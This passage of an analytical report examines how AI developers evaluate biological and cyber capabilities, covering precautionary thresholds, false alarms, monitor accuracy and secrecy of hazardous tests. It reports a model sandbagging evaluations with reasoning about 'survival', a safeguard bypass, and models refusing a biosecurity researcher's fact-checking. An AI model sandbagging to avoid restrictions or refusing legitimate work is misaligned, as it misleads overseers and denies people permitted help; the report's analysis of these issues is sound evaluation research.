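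The trial had no internet-only group and was designed to answer a narrower question. Reflection rates a model's risk as "Limited" if, relative to comparable open-weight models, it neither materially shifts the balance between attackers and defenders nor materially increases the threat. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* instead defines material uplift relative to publicly available research and tools. A model that anyone can download is arguably such a tool, so two developers could adopt this definition and still make different comparisons.

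A new model can be clearly more helpful than the internet but hardly more helpful than an older model that anyone can download, as in the earlier example of novices writing laboratory plans. A developer deciding whether a new release would add to the danger has good reason to compare it with the older model, since an attacker could use that one instead. A government deciding how much to spend on defences needs the comparison with the internet.

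Comparing a model only with its rivals can hide a danger that they all share, and it assumes that attackers could use the rivals just as easily. Reflection says that Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing power of many similar models. If that lets more people get the same advice, Beam can increase the danger even if it helps each user no more than its rivals do. A trial that gives every participant a working model can't measure that increase.

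Comparing a model with the internet alone is also difficult, because search engines now include AI. Hong and colleagues had to block AI-written summaries in search results to keep the internet group free of AI, and four of its 76 members still reported occasionally using AI tools for study. Their comparison estimates what AI as a whole adds to an internet with AI-free search, which most people no longer use.

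A trial could compare a new model with both the internet alone and an existing open-weight model by using three groups, all with internet access: one with no model, one with the existing model, and one with the new model. Reflection says it is in the early stages of wet-lab trials for more capable models. If those trials again compare only one model with another, they could show no difference between two models that both help novices a great deal.

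## Should a doubtful score be treated as a warning?

Developers usually can't wait for a large trial before they release a model, so they often have to decide on safeguards using scores whose meaning is in doubt. One reply to the validity objection is that they should treat this doubt as a warning, because missing a danger would do far more harm than adding unneeded safeguards. A developer that can't rule out a capability should therefore act as if the model had it.

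This precautionary reply doesn't depend on a high score being an accurate measure of danger. But some possible score must be able to rule the danger out. Otherwise, the developer would add safeguards whatever the test showed.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI have used precaution

Anthropic's policy puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. It requires stronger protections if a model reaches a capability threshold, or if the company hasn't yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below one.

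Claude Opus 4 was in this uncertain position in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) compares it with two other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold not to need the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Opus 4 did clearly better than that model on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4 showed smaller gains, and Anthropic judged that it didn't approach the threshold.

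The ASL-3 protections are designed to block help with long projects, not single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. Separate language models, called classifiers, check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also uses more than 100 security controls to stop people from stealing the model.

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI has no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treats it as High anyway. The agent's scores were mixed. It did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting, and it scored below the median expert's 42 per cent on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory procedures.

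OpenAI reasoned that earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that a series of small gains can add up to crossing it. This is a sensible way to handle successive models that each look only slightly more helpful than the last. OpenAI used almost the same wording for GPT-5's reasoning model a month later.

In cybersecurity, High means a model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the first model the company treated as High in this area. OpenAI used three tests: professional capture-the-flag tasks, the CVE-Bench benchmark of weaknesses in web applications, and a set of simulated networks. It considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for High capability. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them all, so OpenAI concluded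 that it could not rule out High capability.

The same companies have also used test results to clear models:

| Date | Model | Area | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | CBRN weapons | Not near the ASL-3 threshold |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | CBRN weapons | ASL-3 protections as a precaution; ASL-4 ruled out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | Treated as High as a precaution |
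| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Cybersecurity | Below High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity | Treated as High as a precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | AI self-improvement | High ruled out |

*Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for the precaution of classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. But Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 shows that precaution at one threshold doesn't remove the need for a valid test. The company could tolerate doubt about whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 because it had ruled out the need for ASL-4, and ruling that out required evidence that the model lacked more dangerous abilities.

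### A rule for acting on doubt

The precautionary reply can be written as a decision rule. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *F* the cost of a false alarm (safeguards on a harmless model) and *M* the cost of a miss (no safeguards on a dangerous one). Adding safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and leaving them off has an expected cost of *pM*. Adding them is therefore the cheaper choice when

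*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a dangerous model does 99 times as much harm as adding safeguards to a harmless one, a developer should add safeguards whenever the chance of danger is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1 per cent. A developer that is 98 per cent sure its model is harmless should still add them, because a 2 per cent chance of danger remains.

Suppose a developer thinks, before any testing, that there is a 10 per cent chance its new model is dangerous. This starting estimate is called the prior. The developer can use a saturated test or one that separates dangerous models from harmless ones much better. A model "passes" if it scores high enough to cause concern. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be dangerous and 900 harmless:

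| | Saturated test | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 95 of 100 (95%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Harmless models that pass | 810 of 900 (90%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |
| Chance of danger after a pass | 10.5% | 35% |
| Chance of danger after a fail | 5.3% | 0.7% |

Only the 0.7 per cent result is below the 1 per cent threshold. The developer should add safeguards after any of the other three results, as it should have done at 10 per cent without running a test.

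The saturated test therefore can't affect the decision. If a developer runs it, sees a high score and adds safeguards, that decision is based nearly entirely on the prior, because the score moved the estimate by only half a percentage point. The same is probably true of many of the biology tests that models now pass easily.

A test is useful here if its results can justify clearing a model. Putting safeguards on all 1,000 models would produce 900 false alarms, costing 900*F*. If the developer instead cleared every model that failed the better test, there would be 180 false alarms and five missed dangerous models. The misses would cost 5 × 99*F* = 495*F*, bringing the total to 675*F*, a quarter less. Clearing the models that fail the saturated test would cost more than putting safeguards on every model, because the same five misses and 810 false alarms would come to 1,305*F*.

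If a model has a 10 per cent prior probability of being dangerous, a low score can clear it only if low scores are at least 11 times as common among harmless models as among dangerous ones. The odds of danger after a result equal the prior odds multiplied by how common the result is among dangerous models and divided by how common it is among harmless ones. To clear the model, a low score must reduce those odds from 1 to 9 (10 per cent) to 1 to 99 (the 1 per cent line). Low scores are 16 times as common among harmless models on the better test (80 per cent against 5) but only twice as common on the saturated one (10 against 5), so only the better test can clear the model.

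The required ratio rises with the stakes. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the line drops to 0.1 per cent, and a fail must be 111 times as common among harmless models as among dangerous ones. Even the better test can't clear the model in that case. If the harm is terrible enough, then under the rule the developer should add safeguards without waiting for any test.

A test can also be useful for raising an alarm if the prior is low enough. With a prior of 0.5 per cent, the developer would start below the 1 per cent line, and a pass on the better test would raise the estimate to 2.3 per cent. A prior that low might be reasonable for a small model built for a narrow purpose, but a leading general-purpose model is more likely to start above the line.

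The rule as written assumes that safeguards prevent all the harm. In February 2026, UK AISI took about ten hours to find a way around one of GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards. Its method worked on 78 per cent of a set of prohibited cyber requests, with up to 200 tries at each. If safeguards prevent only half the harm from a dangerous model, *M* in the formula halves and the line rises from 1 to about 2 per cent. The better test would then clear models more easily, but only because the safeguards prevent less harm.

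These figures are invented, and a real developer would struggle to defend its own. The prior has to account for everything a proxy score leaves out, including whether novices can use the advice, whether attackers can get materials and how many people would try. The precautionary reply therefore moves the validity problem from the score to the prior. A developer could at least publish a range for its prior and say what would change it. A laboratory trial that lowered the prior from 10 to 3 per cent would be more informative than another saturated quiz, even if it didn't change the immediate decision.

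### What it takes to clear a model

The better test in the example wrongly clears 5 per cent of dangerous models. Nobody knows this rate for a real hazard test. It can be low only if attackers need the tested skill from the model, the testers brought out the model's best performance, and the model did not underperform on purpose.

OpenAI argues that the skills it tests are necessary for causing severe harm. It analysed past cyber incidents that caused such harm and found that each required the ability to find advanced weaknesses, automate an attack from start to finish, and operate consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. A model that lacks one of these skills could not have carried out any of those attacks alone.

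This is a reasonable basis for choosing tests, but it has two gaps. First, an attacker can supply a skill that the model lacks, as in the earlier example of a helper who completes one step out of seven. Second, even if a skill is necessary, passing a particular test of it may not be. OpenAI used CVE-Bench to measure consistency, but the benchmark covers only web applications, so a model could fail it and still work consistently against other kinds of software.

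OpenAI had earlier kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, the test meant to measure consistency, that model scored 87 per cent and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90. OpenAI ran three attempts at each of 34 challenges, so if it tested both models in the same way, the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be luck. The difference was clearer on the simulated networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 scenarios at least once and GPT-5.2-Codex solved 8. The network results therefore seem to support the decision to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High better than the CVE-Bench scores do.

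Treating a model as dangerous only if it passes every test also misses more dangerous models than using a single test. Suppose a developer uses three independent tests, each as good as the better test above. A dangerous model would pass all three 86 per cent of the time, so the developer would miss 14 per cent of dangerous models, compared with 5 per cent on a single test. A model that failed at least one test would have a 1.6 per cent chance of being dangerous, which is above the 1 per cent line. Requiring all three passes reduces false alarms, but it makes a failed test weaker evidence that a model is safe. OpenAI also had its safety advisers review other evidence, which may catch some of the dangerous models that this rule misses.

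Poor elicitation can make a model score below its actual ability. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product apparently changed, and the agent began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of searching and running code at length. Its scores on two sets of biology questions fell below those of the older o3. When Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent sometimes gave up or asked for hints against its instructions, and the testers had to restart it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the same model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis, so a test that stopped after an hour could have missed them.

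Refusals cause a similar problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the model refused every question in a test on the stages of creating a biological threat. Counting refusals as wrong answers would give it a score of zero. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes when making decisions about thresholds. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting and unpublished know-how, this raised the model's score from 77 per cent to above the experts' 80 per cent.

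Counting refusals as successes is cautious, but it makes the test less able to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A model that refused every question would get full marks whether or not it knew the answers. Testing a version of the model without trained refusals, as OpenAI did for several of its ChatGPT agent tests, would be more informative.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when its instructions gave it no reason to. In some cases, the model wrote in its reasoning about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo found low overall rates of covert deception, so these cases are not evidence that the model's scores were generally too low.

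But even a little sandbagging can make a rule-out unreliable. In the worked example, 5 per cent of dangerous models fail the better test by chance. If one dangerous model in five also failed on purpose, 24 per cent would fail in total, and the chance that a model that failed is dangerous would rise from 0.7 to 3.2 per cent. A fail would no longer be enough to clear a model once about one dangerous model in 40 failed on purpose. The same limit applies to failures caused by poor elicitation.

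OpenAI ruled out High capability in AI self-improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex using two sets of research and engineering tasks. It published this conclusion alongside Apollo's findings but gave no figure for how often a capable model might fail such tasks. Apollo described sandbagging on knowledge questions, which may not affect engineering work. But Apollo also cautioned that the model's growing ability to sabotage AI research may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model cannot do.

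### What false alarms cost

The precautionary rule depends on *F* as much as on *M*, but developers publish much less about *F*. Anthropic calls false positives inevitable and expects them to affect only a narrow range of traffic. But the people behind that traffic may be doing the work that makes biological attacks and cyberattacks less likely to succeed. A test's consequential validity depends partly on how false positives affect this work.

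Turner (2026) describes one such case in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*. He has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence and now researches AI and biosecurity at the University of Virginia. He asked AI agents to check the facts and statistics in his review of biosecurity tests against the papers it cited. This worked well at first, but then nearly every model he tried refused, apparently because the text discussed subjects such as ways of evading safeguards. He then checked the review by hand.

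Turner's single account doesn't show how often models refuse biologists or which safeguards blocked him. In the human trials, refusals were common in RAND's cyber study and apparently rare in the computer-based biology study. But participants in both studies worked on tasks set by researchers, so neither result shows how often models refuse ordinary scientific or security work.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.3-Codex show how hard it is to separate harmful requests from legitimate ones. OpenAI tested its monitor for cybersecurity conversations on deliberately difficult examples. The monitor caught 78 per cent of the user requests it should have flagged, but only 37 per cent of its flags were correct. For the model's answers, it caught 89 per cent, and only 24 per cent of its flags were correct. OpenAI says it accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous conversations.

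These percentages would be different in ordinary use, where most requests are easier to judge but very few are malicious. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of the dangerous requests and only 1 per cent of the harmless ones. About 11 of every 12 flags would still be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms give reviewers more cases to examine, which can delay them in finding a real attacker.

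False alarms particularly affect security researchers because defenders look for the same weaknesses as attackers. The US testers used GPT-5.3-Codex to find previously unknown bugs, which they planned to report so that developers could fix them. If a safeguard stops a defender from finding a bug, an attacker may find it first. Some of the harm from false alarms is therefore the same kind that safeguards should prevent, so a developer can't treat *F* as mere inconvenience.

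Developers try to reduce this problem with exemptions. OpenAI lets people who often do high-risk security work keep access to advanced capabilities if they verify their identity. Anthropic can exempt organisations from some of its classifiers, but only if it has vetted them and already has a relationship with them. A national laboratory could presumably meet these conditions more easily than a student or an independent researcher.

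Frequent alarms can also make later ones less credible. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent was labelled High because it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, although OpenAI had said it lacked definitive evidence of this. In February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", while the company's blog post said it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks.

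In the worked example, about two out of three models that pass even the better test are harmless. Anyone who reads "High" as "dangerous" would therefore be wrong about most of these models, and might be ignoring the label by the time a model is dangerous. Developers could avoid this by using different labels for a capability they have demonstrated and one they can't rule out, even if both labels require the same safeguards.

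In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that the focus on hypothetical CBRN weapons has drawn attention away from military uses of AI that already affect civilians. Their examples include Gospel and Lavender, which the Israeli military has used to select targets in Gaza. They also point out that a US executive order then in force based its reporting rules on the computing power used to train a model, which in effect exempted current military uses.

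The executive order shows how a rule designed around one danger can fail to cover another. It is weaker evidence that attention to biological weapons caused the neglect, since governments may have their own reasons for not restricting their armed forces. A developer can also add a biological-weapons classifier and still limit military use of its models. But safety staff, journalists and legislators have limited time, so lost attention matters even if nobody can measure it.

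### Who should set the line?

To use the decision rule, someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to AI companies making such decisions. Their paper mainly concerns military systems and came out a month before Anthropic activated ASL-3, but the argument applies to both companies' thresholds.

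Khlaaf and West draw on Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found the study of nuclear risk. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks, while the public and its representatives decide which risks to accept. He proposed that nuclear power cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, with a design target of 0.1. By contrast, Khlaaf and West say, AI companies promise to avoid things like "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the words or giving a number.

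Khlaaf and West also argue that tests of general capabilities are displacing established safety engineering, which examines a particular system in a particular setting. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements rather than using a single test for all vehicles. Khlaaf and West think a set of puzzles similarly cannot show whether a model is safe for a given use.

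Their complaint about who decides is convincing. A company that earns money from a model has an interest in setting *F* high, and one that wants to look responsible or powerful may emphasise *M*. The people who might die in an attack have no say in either estimate. Precaution doesn't solve this, because a company can call any ratio cautious if it never states it.

The engineering comparison is less convincing for deliberate misuse. An engineer can often estimate a valve's chance of failure from the records of similar valves, but attackers choose their methods and change them when safeguards improve. Khlaaf and West also regard many claims about dangerous capabilities as speculative. That view has become harder to defend in cybersecurity since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though there is no comparable event in biology.

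Khlaaf and West acknowledge that agreeing on acceptable risks can take years or decades. Companies have to decide what to do in the meantime, and adding safeguards is better than treating the lack of an agreed limit as permission to do nothing. Companies could make their decisions easier to challenge by publishing the ratio they assumed between the harm of missing a real danger and the harm of adding unnecessary safeguards.

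### Can developers loosen the safeguards later?

Defenders of precaution can reply that a developer can lift protections after a false alarm but can't undo an attack. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust Opus 4's ASL-3 protections if further tests showed the model to be below the threshold. It also wanted to practise using the protections before a model definitely needed them, so even a false alarm would have had some value.

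The strength of this reply depends on the safeguard. A narrow classifier is a small burden and a developer can switch it off, so *F* is small and the line is low. Withholding an open-weight model is a much greater loss to the people who would have used it. If that raises *F* tenfold and *M* stays the same, the line in the worked example moves from 1 to about 9 per cent. A prior of 10 per cent would then only just justify withholding the model, and a fail on even the saturated test would be enough to justify releasing it. But an open release is hard to reverse, which makes a miss worse. If *M* also rose tenfold, the line would return to 1 per cent.

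A developer that added safeguards because its tests couldn't show a model was harmless needs that same evidence to loosen them, and repeating the tests won't provide it. Meanwhile, newer models score higher. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, as a precaution. By February 2026, it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it treated other recent models that way. Yet all the models it compared still scored below the median expert on open-ended questions about laboratory procedures.

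Keeping the label may well have been right, since other scores were above the experts' and capabilities were rising. But a promise to loosen safeguards means more if the developer says beforehand what result would lead it to do so. For example, it might commit to relaxing a classifier if a sufficiently large laboratory trial found that trained biologists gained less than a stated amount from the model. Critics could then dispute that amount before anyone knew the result.

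## Can outsiders check a hazardous test whose content is secret?

Critics don't need to see a test to argue about the score at which a developer should add safeguards, but they often need to read its questions to judge whether it measures danger. Yet a question that closely matches a step in making a weapon may help an attacker as much as a tester. SecureBio calls this a trade-off, because a highly valid test should match a specific threat as closely as possible, which may mean keeping every question private and giving up outside scrutiny. A task in which a model redesigns the genome of a real pathogen is more convincing evidence of danger than a quiz on college virology, but unlike the quiz, it is not safe to publish.

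Public tests look worse than private ones because outsiders can examine them. Because WMDP is public, researchers were able to discover that models answer many of its questions from the answer options alone. A private test might have the same fault without anyone outside the company knowing. A lack of published criticism is therefore not evidence that a private test is good.

Secrecy and outside checking conflict only partly, because some questions in a hazardous test are safe to share. Keeping human cells alive in a dish, for example, is a step towards producing some viruses, but questions about it are harmless because many ordinary laboratories do it. Secrecy also isn't evidence that a test is good, since a developer can keep a poor test secret just as easily.

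### Three reasons for secrecy

Some test content is an information hazard because it could help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), a brief from an industry body for leading AI developers, also identifies the risk of drawing attention to ways of misusing AI. Even questions without answers can be hazardous. Beginners often don't know which details to give a model, so a list of questions written by experts could show an attacker what to ask.

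Developers also hide questions to keep the measurement accurate, because a model that has memorised the answers from its training data will score too high. This doesn't justify hiding questions from an auditor who doesn't train models, and it no longer applies once the developer retires the test. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that publishing one example question carries much less risk of contaminating training data than publishing a whole benchmark.

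Finally, a company may want to protect its trade secrets or its reputation. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some safety information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Ho and Berg raise the possibility that companies test or report too little in order to avoid safety measures that would slow them down. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, note that Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests and that Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. These cases are a good reason not to rely on a company's word when it controls all the evidence, though they don't show that AI companies manipulate or obscure their results.

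A reader can sometimes tell which reason applies by asking who could misuse the missing detail. Ho and Berg give an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, which didn't give the range of the scale used to score a trial where people planned how to acquire a bioweapon. One threshold for significant additional risk was a score five times that of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25 per cent, so the threshold would be 125 per cent, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100.

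Knowing the range would not help an attacker or a model taking the test. Ho and Berg therefore doubt that information hazards explain all the gaps in these reports. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies usually write the reports on tight commercial schedules, so haste may explain some of the gaps.

### What critics can judge without the questions

Critics can assess some kinds of validity evidence from published figures, but other kinds require the questions:

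| Evidence | What published figures can show | What only the questions can show |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Whether repeated runs and separate graders agree | Whether ambiguous wording causes disagreements |
| Comparison with experts | Whether a model outscores a described group of experts | Whether the questions were a fair test of those experts |
| Correlation with other tests | Whether scores add anything to a measure of general ability | Whether two tests share the same fault |
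| Prediction | Whether higher-scoring models help people more in a trial | Which parts of the test account for the link |
| Content coverage | How many questions the developer assigns to each skill | Whether those questions really test the skill |
| Shortcuts | How well models do from the answer options alone | What other clues give away the answer |

Outsiders can estimate how precise a secret test's scores are if they know how many questions it has. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 included a private test of bioweapons knowledge with 33 questions. If a model answered 20 of them correctly, it would score 61 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 44 to 77 per cent. A critic who knows only the score and the number of questions can therefore tell that a gap of a few points between two models is very weak evidence of a real difference.

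Comparing a model with experts can change how its results look. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison was unfair to the experts on the virology test because they had taken the harder, select-all version.

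The answer format also matters. In OpenAI's report on o3, that model and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59 per cent on a version of the virology test with one correct option per question. When SecureBio later tested both models on the harder version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when the report came out, so OpenAI could not have known it was departing from that method.

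Correlations require scores from many models, which outsiders rarely have for private tests. Ho and Berg could not tell how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's acquisition trial, although they considered it about as capable overall as Opus 4. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Elon Musk has proposed that rival AI companies test one another's models before release. This could supply some of the missing scores without making any questions public. But if the model's developer ran it on its servers during the test, the developer would receive the questions and would have to promise not to keep them or train on them.

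Someone who holds the questions can also run a check and publish only the result. For example, a developer could give models the answer options from a secret test without the questions and report how often they chose correctly, which would reveal nothing dangerous. Content coverage is much harder to check this way, because a critic may be looking for a skill that the developer never thought to include.

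### What developers disclosed in 2025

Of the eight companies that Ho and Berg compared, Anthropic had published the most. It reported ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's section also appeared substantially shorter than those for some of its earlier models. Even with the most open companies, Ho and Berg had to take the results largely on trust. Outside tests by UK AISI and RAND compared more models, but they were less frequent and some did not name the models.

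McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, a reporting standard, to fill such gaps. (The name stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports".) They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The first version covers question-based tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

- **Threat:** what kind of attacker and misuse the test concerns, which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and one example question with an answer.
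- **Construction and marking:** how many questions there are, what form the answers take, who wrote the answer key and how well the graders agreed.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model took the test, with which safeguards, prompts and tools.
- **Performance:** the average or best score, its uncertainty and the number of runs.
- **Comparison:** how human experts scored and how the testers recruited them, or why there is no human comparison.
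- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, what result would have changed its mind, how it expects future models to perform, how long staff had to study the results before release, and who disagreed.

A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. A developer can leave out sensitive details without losing points if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes that body's statement about them.

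A high STREAM score is not evidence that the tests are valid. McCaslin and colleagues state that the standard covers only the quality of reporting, and that a report on highly flawed tests can meet it if the report gives outsiders enough information to see the flaws. They also warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports on o3, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria compared, at least one partly met another eight, and none met the remaining seven. No report gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or the specific results that would have overturned its conclusions. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory procedures, but only 8 of the 22 that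 applied to a set of long-form questions on biological risk.

All three researchers had also helped write STREAM, and the companies could not have followed it because their reports came out first. The researchers did send their assessments to the companies for comment. They think reporting has become more detailed over time, and three reports from 2025 are weak evidence about what companies publish now.

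### Ways of opening a secret test

The easiest remedy is to publish a redacted example. STREAM illustrates this with an invented question about how to enhance some characteristic of a pathogen through genetic modification. The example hides the characteristic, the pathogen and about a thousand words of the answer, but it still shows that the model must give detailed steps and states how hard the question is relative to the rest of the test. A critic can use this to judge what kind of task the model performed, but not whether the answer key is correct.

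In a March 2025 brief, the Frontier Model Forum also recommends publishing one redacted question from each benchmark. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined did so, although the earliest came out a month after the brief.

The developer's choice of example can mislead. Suppose 10 of a test's 33 questions have nothing to do with weapons. The developer could publish one of the other 23 and never reveal the problem. An outsider who drew five questions at random would have an 86 per cent chance of getting at least one irrelevant question. Redacted examples are therefore much more useful when an outsider picks them at random.

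Another remedy is to write the questions about less harmful organisms, as Meta's experts did for the BioKnowledge Proxy. A developer can publish more of such a test, so critics can look for wrong answers and shortcuts. But they need to know whether the substitute organism is similar enough to the dangerous one. If the dangerous organism is harder to grow or store, a model's good advice about the substitute may not apply to it, and fully explaining the difference might itself be hazardous.

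Vetted reviewers can read the real questions, check the answer key, look for missing skills and try to answer the questions from the options alone. Two virologists could separately mark each question as relevant or irrelevant to the stated threat, and the developer could publish the share of questions that both marked relevant. The public would then have a figure for content coverage, but would still have to trust the choice of virologists.

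The Frontier Model Forum's general guidelines for tiered disclosure would restrict more than the test questions. Companies would share fully specified threat models and detailed interpretations of proxy tests only with trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers. The public would get the research question, an outline of the method, the main findings and the study's limitations. But developers use the threat model and the interpretation to explain why a quiz score should count as evidence about a weapon. If they withheld both altogether, public critics could not challenge the inference that is most in doubt. STREAM's requirement is a better compromise, because it asks for the type of attacker, the kind of misuse and a short justification of the test, which a developer can usually give without describing how to make anything.

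### Private access for auditors

Auditors can see more than test questions if a company lets them work inside it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted content. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that METR has promised to describe the limits of its access in its report.

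With such access, METR could check whether the company ran the tests it describes, tried hard enough to get the model's best performance and reported all unfavourable results. The right to dispute redactions is valuable because the public can at least learn when the auditor thinks the company is hiding too much.

SecureBio has fewer rights, although its work for Anthropic is the most relevant to biological tests. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and CNA reports that evaluators at SecureBio's level need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding those rights after the review. SecureBio also developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic has used. That should help it notice if the test is misused, but it is less well placed to judge whether the test was a good choice.

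OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the partners credible but argues that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic on employee-level access. Before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that information companies regard as intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Elicitation methods are probably an example, and withholding them makes validity harder to judge, because a low score means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the testers tried to elicit the capability.

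SecureBio thinks that sharing a test privately with auditors and publicly describing its method in detail reduce the trade-off only "a little bit". That may be too pessimistic about faults that a competent auditor would look for, such as a wrong answer key. SecureBio's view is more plausible for faults that nobody anticipates, because a few auditors are less likely to find them than hundreds of researchers with a public dataset.

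Government institutes can write tests that no company sees in advance. Critics then know that the developer didn't choose the questions or mark the answers, and the institute can compare models from several companies on the same scale. But critics can't read the questions, so they have to trust the institute's judgement about what matters. The institute's access to models may also depend on the developers' consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* describes the company's agreements with the US and UK institutes as voluntary. Institutes in two countries could reduce the need for trust by examining each other's questions and publishing their disagreements.

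### Self-judgement and restraint

Khlaaf and West object to AI companies deciding which risks are acceptable. If a company also writes, runs and grades a secret test, it controls the evidence for its decision. OpenAI says outside assessment protects against self-confirmation. But CNA reports that experts are concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which gives reviewers who want more work a reason to be lenient.

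Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, doubts that outside testing is enough even when it finds a problem, because testers need other tools to change what companies do (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). A paper she co-wrote also warns that companies may gain undue influence over their overseers or use regulation to keep out competitors, and that a focus on catastrophe may miss harms to civil rights.

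Nobody can take back a dangerous fact once it is published, and every additional reader of a secret test might leak it. If each reader independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the test, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 per cent with five readers and 39 per cent with fifty. These risks are a strong biosecurity argument against publishing the most specific questions, or even circulating them widely.

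The need to keep some questions secret doesn't justify letting the developer be the only judge. Five reviewers chosen by a public body would be no more likely to leak the questions than five equally careful reviewers chosen by the company, and they would have less reason to please it. Keeping questions secret also doesn't require withholding the number of questions, the marking scale or the experts' scores. So the biosecurity side is right that some questions should stay secret, but the ethics-side critics are right about who should choose the reviewers and what companies should publish.

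The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want more transparency when a company claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, partly because outsiders need to be able to check a safety claim. If the model has the capability, a detailed report might show attackers what to exploit. But readers could then learn to treat an unusually vague report as a sign that the model did well on the hazardous tests. A company could avoid this by giving independent reviewers the same details whatever the result.

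### What companies and laws promise

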